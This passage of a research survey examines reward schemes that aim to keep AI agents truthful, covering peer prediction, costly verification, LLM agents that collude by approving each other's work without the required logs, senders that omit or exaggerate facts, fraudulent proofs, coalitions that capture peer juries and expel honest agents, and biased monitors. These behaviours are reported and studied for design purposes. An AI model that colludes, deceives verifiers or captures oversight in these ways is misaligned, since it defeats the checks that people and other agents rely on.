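The researchers point out that such correlations are usually low when one of the quantities can only be right or wrong, but this does not explain the negative values. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. They advise testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best, so in practice the method does need some access to the truth.

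The share of questions on which the honest copy outscored the deceptive one also varied, from 44% to 81%, depending on the expert and the models it scored. The highest figure, by a very small margin, came from a 7-billion-parameter expert scoring 1.5-billion-parameter models, although the method is supposed to work better when the expert is smaller than the models. Average scores correlated strongly with average accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but the correlation was near zero in the humanities (0.02) and negative in general knowledge (−0.56). Peer prediction also takes more computing than a judge, with the full set of questions requiring 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor instead of 10 to 30.

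Both theorems cover only the case where a single agent lies. In an appendix on collusion, the researchers varied how many of four copies were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single liar scored below the honest copies, but when two or three copies lied, the liars scored higher. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copies usually kept their advantage, although the results were mixed with three liars. On average, a liar would still have gained by switching to honesty while the other copies stayed the same, however many of them lied. The copies followed fixed instructions and did not coordinate, so the test covers a dishonest majority but not agents that learn to collude.

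### Models that judge each other's verdicts

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* scores short verdicts instead of long answers. One model writes an answer to a question, and several others judge whether the answer is correct. The method divides a batch of questions into two sets. For each pair of judges, it calculates Kong's determinant on each set and multiplies the two results. A judge's reward is the sum of these products over all its partners. The model that writes the answers earns a reward when its answers match the judges' majority verdict.

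The program takes the probability each judge gives to "correct" and adjusts it step by step towards verdicts that earn more, much like the multiplicative weights algorithm. The models' own weights do not change. In the experiments, the program ran for ten rounds on eight tasks.

Kong's guarantee that honesty is a dominant strategy still applies if each judge treats all tasks alike and forming a verdict takes no effort. Because of the second condition, the guarantee doesn't account for judges that approve answers without checking them. The paper adds a proof that the judges' policies converge to a truthful equilibrium. The proof applies only to judges that are already nearly honest, because it keeps every policy close to an honest one and assumes that the reward has a single peak in that region. It doesn't cover judges that have settled on always giving the same verdict or on reporting the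 opposite of their judgment.

The adjustment step also conflicts with Kong's condition, because it changes the verdict on each question separately. If each set has four questions, two judges earn the maximum of 16 when they agree on every question and mark exactly two answers per set as correct. If all four answers in a set are correct, two perfect judges earn nothing. The program can therefore push verdicts towards an even split.

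The paper assumes that judges' errors are independent given the truth, on the grounds that the models run separately. Results from Kohli and from Gorbett and colleagues show that running models separately does not guarantee this. Shared errors also raise the reward. Two judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, as in the coin example, earn as much as two perfect judges if they always make the same mistakes.

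The experiments used three judges with 7 billion parameters each. The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on two tests of school science, one test of general knowledge, and one test of graduate-level science. One of the other methods rewards the answering model and a judge for agreeing.

| Test | Best single judge before | Best other method | Majority after peer elicitation |
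|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

The improvements over the other methods reach about 11 percentage points, but a user who picked the best judge would have gained between 1 and 8. On GPQA, which has four options per question, every figure is below the 25% expected from guessing. The weaker judges improved most, one of them from 57.2% to 86.2% on ARC-Challenge. This shows that the judges learned from each other's verdicts, but the researchers did not run the same three judges with a plain reward for agreement, so we can't tell whether the determinant rule was responsible.

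### Learning to hedge for a shared reward

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, trained models to report how much they know, but used no peer-prediction score. One copy of Gemma2-9B received a question and passed it to two other copies, one that could search Wikipedia and one that could search medical abstracts. Each of these helpers replied with an answer that it marked as either confident or a hedge, and the first copy chose a final answer. All three copies shared one reward, the accuracy of the final answer minus a small penalty for each search. The reward included no penalty for misleading messages.

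The researchers use a simplified game to explain why this can work. Each helper either searches and answers confidently, or guesses and hedges. The asker takes the confident answer, and picks at random if both helpers reply in the same way. Suppose helper A is right 80% of the time after a search, helper B only 30%, and either is right 30% of the time when guessing. A search costs 0.05. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

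| | B searches, answers confidently | B guesses and hedges |
|---|---|---|
| A searches, answers confidently | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| A guesses and hedges | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.30, 0.30 |

A should search regardless of what B does, and B should then hedge, because false confidence would hide A's better answer. This is the only equilibrium in which neither helper randomises. If B's searches were right 78% of the time, there would be a second such equilibrium, in which B searches and A hedges. A hedge would then no longer show which helper had the worse source.

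For training, the researchers sampled 32 conversations per question, found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward, and trained the model on the best conversation that followed that sequence. Averaging kept them from choosing a sequence because of a lucky guess. The model had searched at least 96% of the time before training, and after three rounds it searched far less often. Its answers also improved when its search tool did not suit the question. For example, when the tool searched medical abstracts and the questions were about obscure people and things, the model's score for matching the correct answer rose from 0.11 to 0.24. On one unfamiliar set of questions where Wikipedia was useful, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.43, probably because the model searched too little.

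When the asker could see which helper had sent each reply, the model's hedging matched its actual uncertainty less closely. An asker that can choose replies by source needs the confidence marks less, so the shared reward does less to keep them accurate. The method requires receivers that use the messages, known correct answers for the reward, and agents with no conflict of interest. The competing hunters meet the last condition only if the designer gives them one shared reward.

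### When a message changes the answer it predicts

The models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* answer without seeing each other's replies, so a sender can raise its score only by giving information about what the verifier would have said anyway. A hunter's companion, however, reads the message before it moves. If the companion knows nothing and goes where the message says 90% of the time, an expert would give a move west a probability of 0.5 without the message and 0.9 after hearing "west". The sender then averages 0.37 per message, whether the message is true or false, because it is scored on its influence on the companion rather than on information about the prey.

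The slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* list self-fulfilling forecasts as an open question. For trained agents, a designer can avoid the problem by recording the companion's intended action before it reads the message, or by asking a copy of the companion that never receives the message. The program then scores the message against this independent choice. If the companion knows nothing, this scoring still won't detect a lie, but it will no longer reward lying.

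Even then, results on question answering do not carry over directly to competing agents, because the models in these experiments gained nothing from a false answer beyond the score it received. When agents can gain something else by lying, the designer again has to scale up the score until the loss in score from lying exceeds that gain.

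## Verifiers with interests of their own

A penalty for lying deters a sender only if the verifier looks for the truth and reports what it finds. As the coin game showed, a verifier that collects the fines can profit by contradicting honest messages. A verifier may also lose more by checking a message than it gains, or earn more by approving a message than by examining it.

### When a check costs something

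Suppose a hunter hears that the prey is in the west. It can check by walking to a lookout point, which costs it 0.05, and it loses 0.5 if it believes a false message. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of such messages are false. If senders were always honest, the hunter would stop checking, and senders could then lie safely. If the hunter always checked, senders would stop lying, and it would pay for checks that found nothing. In equilibrium, both sides therefore act partly at random:

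- The sender lies with probability k/L, where k is the cost of a check and L is what the verifier loses by believing a lie.
- The verifier checks with probability g/(g + β), where g is what the sender gains from an undetected lie and β is the fine for a detected one.

The fine appears only in the verifier's formula, so a larger fine makes checks rarer and leaves the rate of lying unchanged. With k = 0.05 and L = g = 0.5, the rates are:

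| Fine β | Verifier checks | Sender lies | Sender lies if the verifier keeps the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 4.5 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 49.5 | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

If the verifier keeps the fines, they pay for its checks, and larger fines do reduce lying. This arrangement is safe only if the verifier has to prove the lie, for instance by showing where the prey is. A designer can also set the rate of checks in advance, as the teacher does in Meir and colleagues' exam scheme, but must then keep checking after everyone has become honest.

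*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes MixTalk, a game in which language models face the same choice. The sender knows several facts about, say, an insurance claim, a job applicant or a used car. It writes a message that may leave some of them out, and its payoff falls slightly with each fact it states. The receiver can check some of the facts with tools that are not always reliable, and then estimates all of them. Its payoff falls with its errors and with each check it makes. The sender wants the receiver to be accurate about some facts and to overestimate others.

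If a fully reliable tool contradicts a stated fact, the sender is penalised. The receiver gets none of the penalty, and its only reason to check is to improve its own estimate. The sender can also easily avoid the penalty by exaggerating facts that no tool can check or by omitting awkward ones. In one example, a hospital's agent reports a lab test and a diagnosis but omits the patient's risk factors. The insurer's agent checks part of the message and notices the omission, but it draws the wrong conclusion from it and assesses the claim too favourably.

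Mahmud and colleagues ran tournaments between five models in these three settings. Senders shifted between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving facts out, depending on what the receiver could verify. Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers, so a designer shouldn't choose a verifier by how well it argues. The researchers also summarised the best tournament games as advice and added it to the receivers' prompts. This improved the receivers' payoffs across settings and senders, so some of the bad checking came from a lack of skill, which is easier to fix than a lack of motive.

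### Two agents that approve each other's work

A MixTalk receiver is worse off whenever it believes a false claim, but a verifier that earns points for correct verdicts has less reason to check work when most of what it reviews is good. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang built a game around this situation in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). In *PROVE* (2026), Luo, Fu and colleagues describe the game, explain why the agents stop following its rule, and train a model to follow that rule.

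Two copies of a language model play ten episodes. In each episode, each copy uses software tools to solve its own task, such as analysing code or searching data. The two exchange messages and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's tool calls. But a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and the five messages an agent may send carry about 1,000 in total. The complete log can't fit in the messages, so the rule always requires the agents to reject.

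Both agents earn 10 points for each of the two verdicts that is correct, and each agent finds out whether its own verdict was right. Each then writes a private note that stays in its memory for later episodes. An episode counts as collusive if both accept without the log.

In the original study, agents began to accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models, but never in the first episode. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues reserved for testing, the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91.5% of its own tasks, more than any other model, and colluded in 82% of episodes.

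Luo and colleagues attribute this to how points are awarded. Without the log, a verifier knows only that its partner is right with some probability p. Accepting scores 10p on average and rejecting scores 10(1 − p), so accepting blindly scores higher whenever p is above one half. In this game p is about 0.87, so accepting averages about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3. An agent that keeps to the rule is told it was wrong about 87% of the time. Like the no-regret learners that settled on invented signals, these agents do well by the feedback they get without checking anything.

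The designer could add a penalty D for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, a wrong rejection earns −1, and a wrong acceptance earns −(1 + D). The averages are then:

- p − (1 − p)(1 + D) for accepting
- (1 − p) − p for rejecting

Accepting earns more whenever 2p is greater than (1 − p)(2 + D). To make rejection the better choice, the penalty must therefore satisfy

D > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

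| p, chance that the partner is right | D must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 2.7 |
| 0.87 | 11.4 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 196 |

The formula divides by 1 − p for much the same reason that Ohsawa's threshold divides by λ. The penalty applies only when the partner has made a mistake, and a good partner rarely makes one. The penalty must therefore be larger for more competent agents, and the right value changes as they learn. Rare, large penalties also make the reward noisy. At p = 0.87, a penalty of 11.4 raises the standard deviation of the reward for accepting from 0.67 to 4.5.

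A verdict can only be "accept" or "reject", which is part of the problem. A verifier that could answer "unchecked, but 87% likely to be right" would be both honest and accurate. Under the quadratic rule, that answer would score 0.77 on average, while a verifier that read the log and became certain would score 1.

If the designer can tell whether the log arrived, a fine for accepting without it can be much smaller. Blind acceptance gains 10(2p − 1) points over rejection, which is less than 10 if partners sometimes make mistakes, so a fixed fine of 10 points is enough for any p. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) includes this fine among the changes it tests, in a version of the game with two rounds of messages. But a fine may not stop agents that are already in the habit of accepting blindly. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of that paper, colluding agents kept accepting unchecked work after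 the incentive had gone, and also with a new partner.

The habit forms in the agents' notes, because the models' weights don't change during the game. In the public records of the original study, 98 of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. Agents that were still rejecting started accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% of the time after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and zero. A note might only record a change of mind that had other causes. But agents in the original study also colluded less when they could see less of their shared history, which suggests that memory matters.

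### Rewarding the evidence

PROVE leaves the game, its points and the agents' memory as they were, and changes only the reward that trains the model:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting earns 1 more than accepting whatever p is, so the designer doesn't need to tune a penalty. A correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without it, so a model that rejects everything doesn't get the highest reward. The program checks whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and searching for them in the partner's messages. At least 99% of the pieces must appear exactly, ignoring spaces.

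PROVE uses the same weights to solve tasks, write messages and give verdicts, and it rewards each activity separately. A message earns the average reward of the two verdicts that follow, because it affects what both agents can check. A note earns the reward of the agent's next verdict. An agent's work on its own task earns 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The program then compares each step with the same step in three other runs of the same tasks. If it gave each run a single score, it would also reinforce the unsupported acceptances in any run that was slightly better than the rest.

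Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. In some of these the log could get through, so the model also practised accepting. They then tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
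| The same, when the partner is untrained | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

(The first three rows come from games in which the log can't get through.)

After training, only 1% of episodes were collusive. The 95% interval for the change in tasks solved runs from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0, so a modest loss remains possible. After four of the twelve training rounds, a version that did not reward the agents' own work solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% for the full method. The trained model still followed the rule when the researchers reworded it or halved or doubled the message length. It colluded in at most 1.7% of episodes in these tests, compared with 40% to 52% for the untrained model.

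The test with an untrained partner is the most useful one for a designer who can't train every agent in a system. It also shows that agents in this game can "collude" without agreeing to. The untrained agent accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts even though its trained partner almost always rejected, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. Each agent's verdict earns it the same points whatever the other's verdict is, so each can learn on its own to stop checking.

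Trained agents received more misleading feedback than untrained ones because they rejected more often. They were told that a rejection was wrong 164 times over the test, compared with 50 times for untrained agents. After such feedback, trained agents wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% for untrained agents. When they did write one, they broke the rule in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% for untrained agents.

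### What a fixed evidence check misses

PROVE rewards an agent for receiving the log, whether or not the agent reads it. Once the log arrives, an agent that accepts without opening it still earns 2p − 1 on average, or 0.74 at p = 0.87. Careful reading can add at most 0.26, which shrinks as partners improve. So the problem PROVE removes for missing logs remains, in a milder form, for logs that arrive.

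The results are consistent with this. The trained agents became much better at following the rule but only a little better at finding mistakes. Across all games, the share of verdicts that accept bad work fell from 9.8% to 4.0%. Most of that drop came from games where the log can't arrive and the trained agents reject nearly everything, good or bad. In games where the log can arrive, the reported percentages imply that untrained agents accepted 18 of 26 faulty answers and trained agents accepted 15 of 28.

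Matching text word for word also causes errors. Where the log could get through, 36% of the trained model's acceptances that were counted as unsupported came after the partner had sent the whole log in a slightly different format. Another 27% came after at least 90% of the log had arrived. A looser check that compared only letters and digits cut acceptances without the log from 33% to 21% of verdicts.

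Luo and colleagues tested their method in a single environment and say it doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess. It suits a rule like "accept the code only if the tests pass" but not "accept the argument only if it is convincing." The agents must also be unable to alter the evidence, which could be signed tool outputs or a log that nobody can edit.

The method also requires more information than peer prediction, because the program needs the correct answers to reward a verdict based on the log and the agents' own work. A designer could use it to train honest verifiers on problems with known answers, then have them check messages whose truth nobody knows. The paper's experiments don't test that second step.

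### Juries of a hundred agents

In a larger group, a designer can ask several agents to judge each case, so that one careless or dishonest verifier matters less. *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a Google DeepMind paper posted on 4 December 2026, tested this. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the researchers had 100 agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean 4, a language in which software can check proofs. Most agents used two versions of Gemini 4. The study covered 37 conditions in more than 200 simulations.

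In some conditions, the agents could retract proofs from their shared library and expel members. In these tests, they retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender, and punished no honest agent, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. Without these powers, fraudulent proofs made up 44% to 50% of all proofs.

An earlier DeepMind experiment suggests why the powers matter. Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 472* that 100 agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro also worked on 71 conjectures and were told not to cheat. When cheating spread through the group, 9% took part readily, 5% joined after hesitating, 24% refused and raised the alarm, and 62% never noticed. The objectors warned other agents and filed reports, but they could not enforce the rule. Some of the hesitant agents gave in because the cheats kept getting credit. About a quarter of the group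 was willing to act as verifiers without any reward, which the inspection game's purely selfish players would never do. These shares come from one run, so they may not hold for other groups.

The peer juries failed when dishonest agents acted together. EconoTimes reports that a coalition with about a 50% share of the system could take over the juries and use them to remove honest agents. Juries drawn at random that decide by majority would have roughly this weakness. The following table shows how often a coalition would hold a majority on such a jury, if each juror is an independent draw from the whole group:

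| Coalition's share | Jury of 5 | Jury of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 40% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 79% |

Larger juries favor whichever side has the majority, so they protect honest agents only while those agents outnumber the coalition. Once they don't, expulsions make the imbalance worse. If a coalition of 50 agents in a group of 100 expels ten honest members, its share rises to 56%, and it controls 67% of later 15-member juries. A system that worked well when the coalition made up 45% of the group could therefore collapse soon after the coalition passes half.

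Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better in DeepMind's tests. This protection depends on who appoints the jurors, since a coalition that could choose the police would control them too. Mathematical proofs are also an easier case, because anyone who suspects fraud can check the proof itself. Jurors who had to decide whether a hunter saw the prey would have much less evidence. Agents can also form a coalition without a secret agreement if many of them are copies of one model and share the same goals.

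### A monitor with a bias

A single monitor that sees exactly what is wrong with another agent may still approve it for the wrong reasons. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary paper, analyses this case by applying the economics of incentives to AI agents whose goals and abilities the designer doesn't know.

In their model, an agent sees a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and picks an action. The human wants the action to equal the number, but the agent wants it to exceed the number by b. A monitor knows b but never sees the number, and it wants the action to exceed the number by w. The monitor can approve the agent or replace the agent's action with a fixed 0.5. The human's average loss is b² if the monitor approves and 1/12, or about 0.083, if it doesn't.

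An unbiased monitor should approve an agent with a bias of up to 0.29 in either direction. A monitor with a bias w of 0.1 approves any agent with a bias between −0.21 and 0.41, so it is too lenient with agents biased in its own direction and too strict with agents biased in the opposite direction. If it approves an agent with a bias of 0.4, the human's loss is 0.16, nearly twice the loss from the fixed action.

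Giving this monitor more power can help the human. If the monitor can set the agent's rewards, it makes the agent choose the true number plus 0.1, so the human loses only 0.01 however biased the agent is. Suppose the agent has either a bias of 0.3 or no bias. Simple approval is best for the human if the probability of bias is below about 9%, and control over rewards is best if it is above about 12%. Between those values, it is best to let the monitor limit the agent's range of actions. Bergemann and colleagues also construct a restricted menu of rewards from which a monitor of any bias would choose one that leads the agent to the human's preferred action. These results all assume that the monitor can observe the agent's bias perfectly.

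### What beliefs about each other can secure

Bergemann and colleagues also drop the separate monitor and let agents check each other through a peer score. Each agent has a type, which covers what it wants, what it can do and what it believes about the other agents. All agents report their types at the same moment. The designer then tells each one what to do and rewards it in three parts:

1. It scores the forecast of the other agents' reports that follows from the agent's own report, using the quadratic rule multiplied by a constant Λ.
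2. It subtracts whatever an agent of the reported type would gain from the recommended action.
3. It imposes an unlimited penalty for any other action.

The first part extends Miller and colleagues' method by having each agent report its goals as well as its observations. The score treats both as evidence about the other agents. The second part removes the agent's private interest in the decision, as Boutilier's payments do for a forecaster.

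Their worked example could describe two agents that each inspect half of a program before its release. The program is sound with probability one half, in which case neither agent finds a fault. If it is unsound, exactly one agent finds a fault, and each is equally likely to do so. Both agents want the program released either way, while the human wants it released only if it is sound.

An agent that has found no fault should give a 2/3 chance that the other found none either. An agent that has found a fault can be certain that the other found none. Before multiplying by Λ, the scores are:

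| Agent's report | The other reports no fault | The other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found nothing averages 5/9 by saying so and 1/3 by inventing a fault. An agent that found a fault gets 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. Honesty earns 2/9 more in both cases. Both kinds of agent value a release equally, so the second part of the reward cancels that value exactly, and any positive Λ is enough to make honesty the better choice.

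Λ has to be larger if the agents' wishes differ in ways they can hide. Suppose an agent that has found a fault values a release at 5, while one that has found none values it at 1. An agent that hid the fault would have only 1 subtracted from its 5 and keep a gain of 4, so Λ must be at least 4 ÷ (2/9) = 18. In general, Λ must be at least M/δ, where M is the largest gain from being mistaken for another type and δ is the smallest squared distance between two types' forecasts. This bound has the same form as Tian's ratio of gain to lost score.

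With a large enough Λ, the designer can bring about any behaviour the agents are capable of, without knowing beforehand what they want. The proof needs strong conditions, including that different types have different beliefs about the other agents. Otherwise δ is zero and no Λ works. For example, if two hunters have seen the same cells and expect the same of their companions, but only one wants to keep the prey for itself, the designer can't use the score to distinguish them.

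Copies of one model might satisfy this condition better than unrelated models, because a copy with a hidden goal could reasonably expect the others to have it too. But small differences in belief require enormous rewards. If one type assigns a 50% chance that its companion has the goal and another assigns 51%, δ is 0.0002 and Λ must be 5,000 times M. Bergemann and colleagues accept unlimited rewards because rewarding an AI agent need not cost money, but a designer still has to get a model to learn from such large and noisy rewards.

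The designer must also know what each possible type believes, even though she doesn't know which type she is facing. The agents can have different priors, which relaxes one of Miller and colleagues' assumptions, but she must know them all. Bergemann and colleagues contrast this requirement with Qiu and colleagues' method, where another language model supplies the forecast. If the designer is wrong about a type's beliefs, a false report may score higher than an honest one, as it did when the scorer had the wrong base rate for the prey.

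In the general result, the reward can also depend on the true state of the world, because an agent's gain from an action may depend on that state. The designer would then have to learn the truth before giving the reward, which peer prediction is meant to make unnecessary. The example avoids this problem only because both agents want a release whether or not the program is sound.

The result also doesn't exclude other equilibria. In the example, one agent could always report "no fault" and the other always "fault", whatever they find. The first then gets 1/9 and would drop to −1 by switching, while the second gets 1 and would drop to 7/9, so neither gains by switching alone. The second also earns more than the 2/3 it would average if both were honest. The program is never released, so the human gets the right outcome only half the time.
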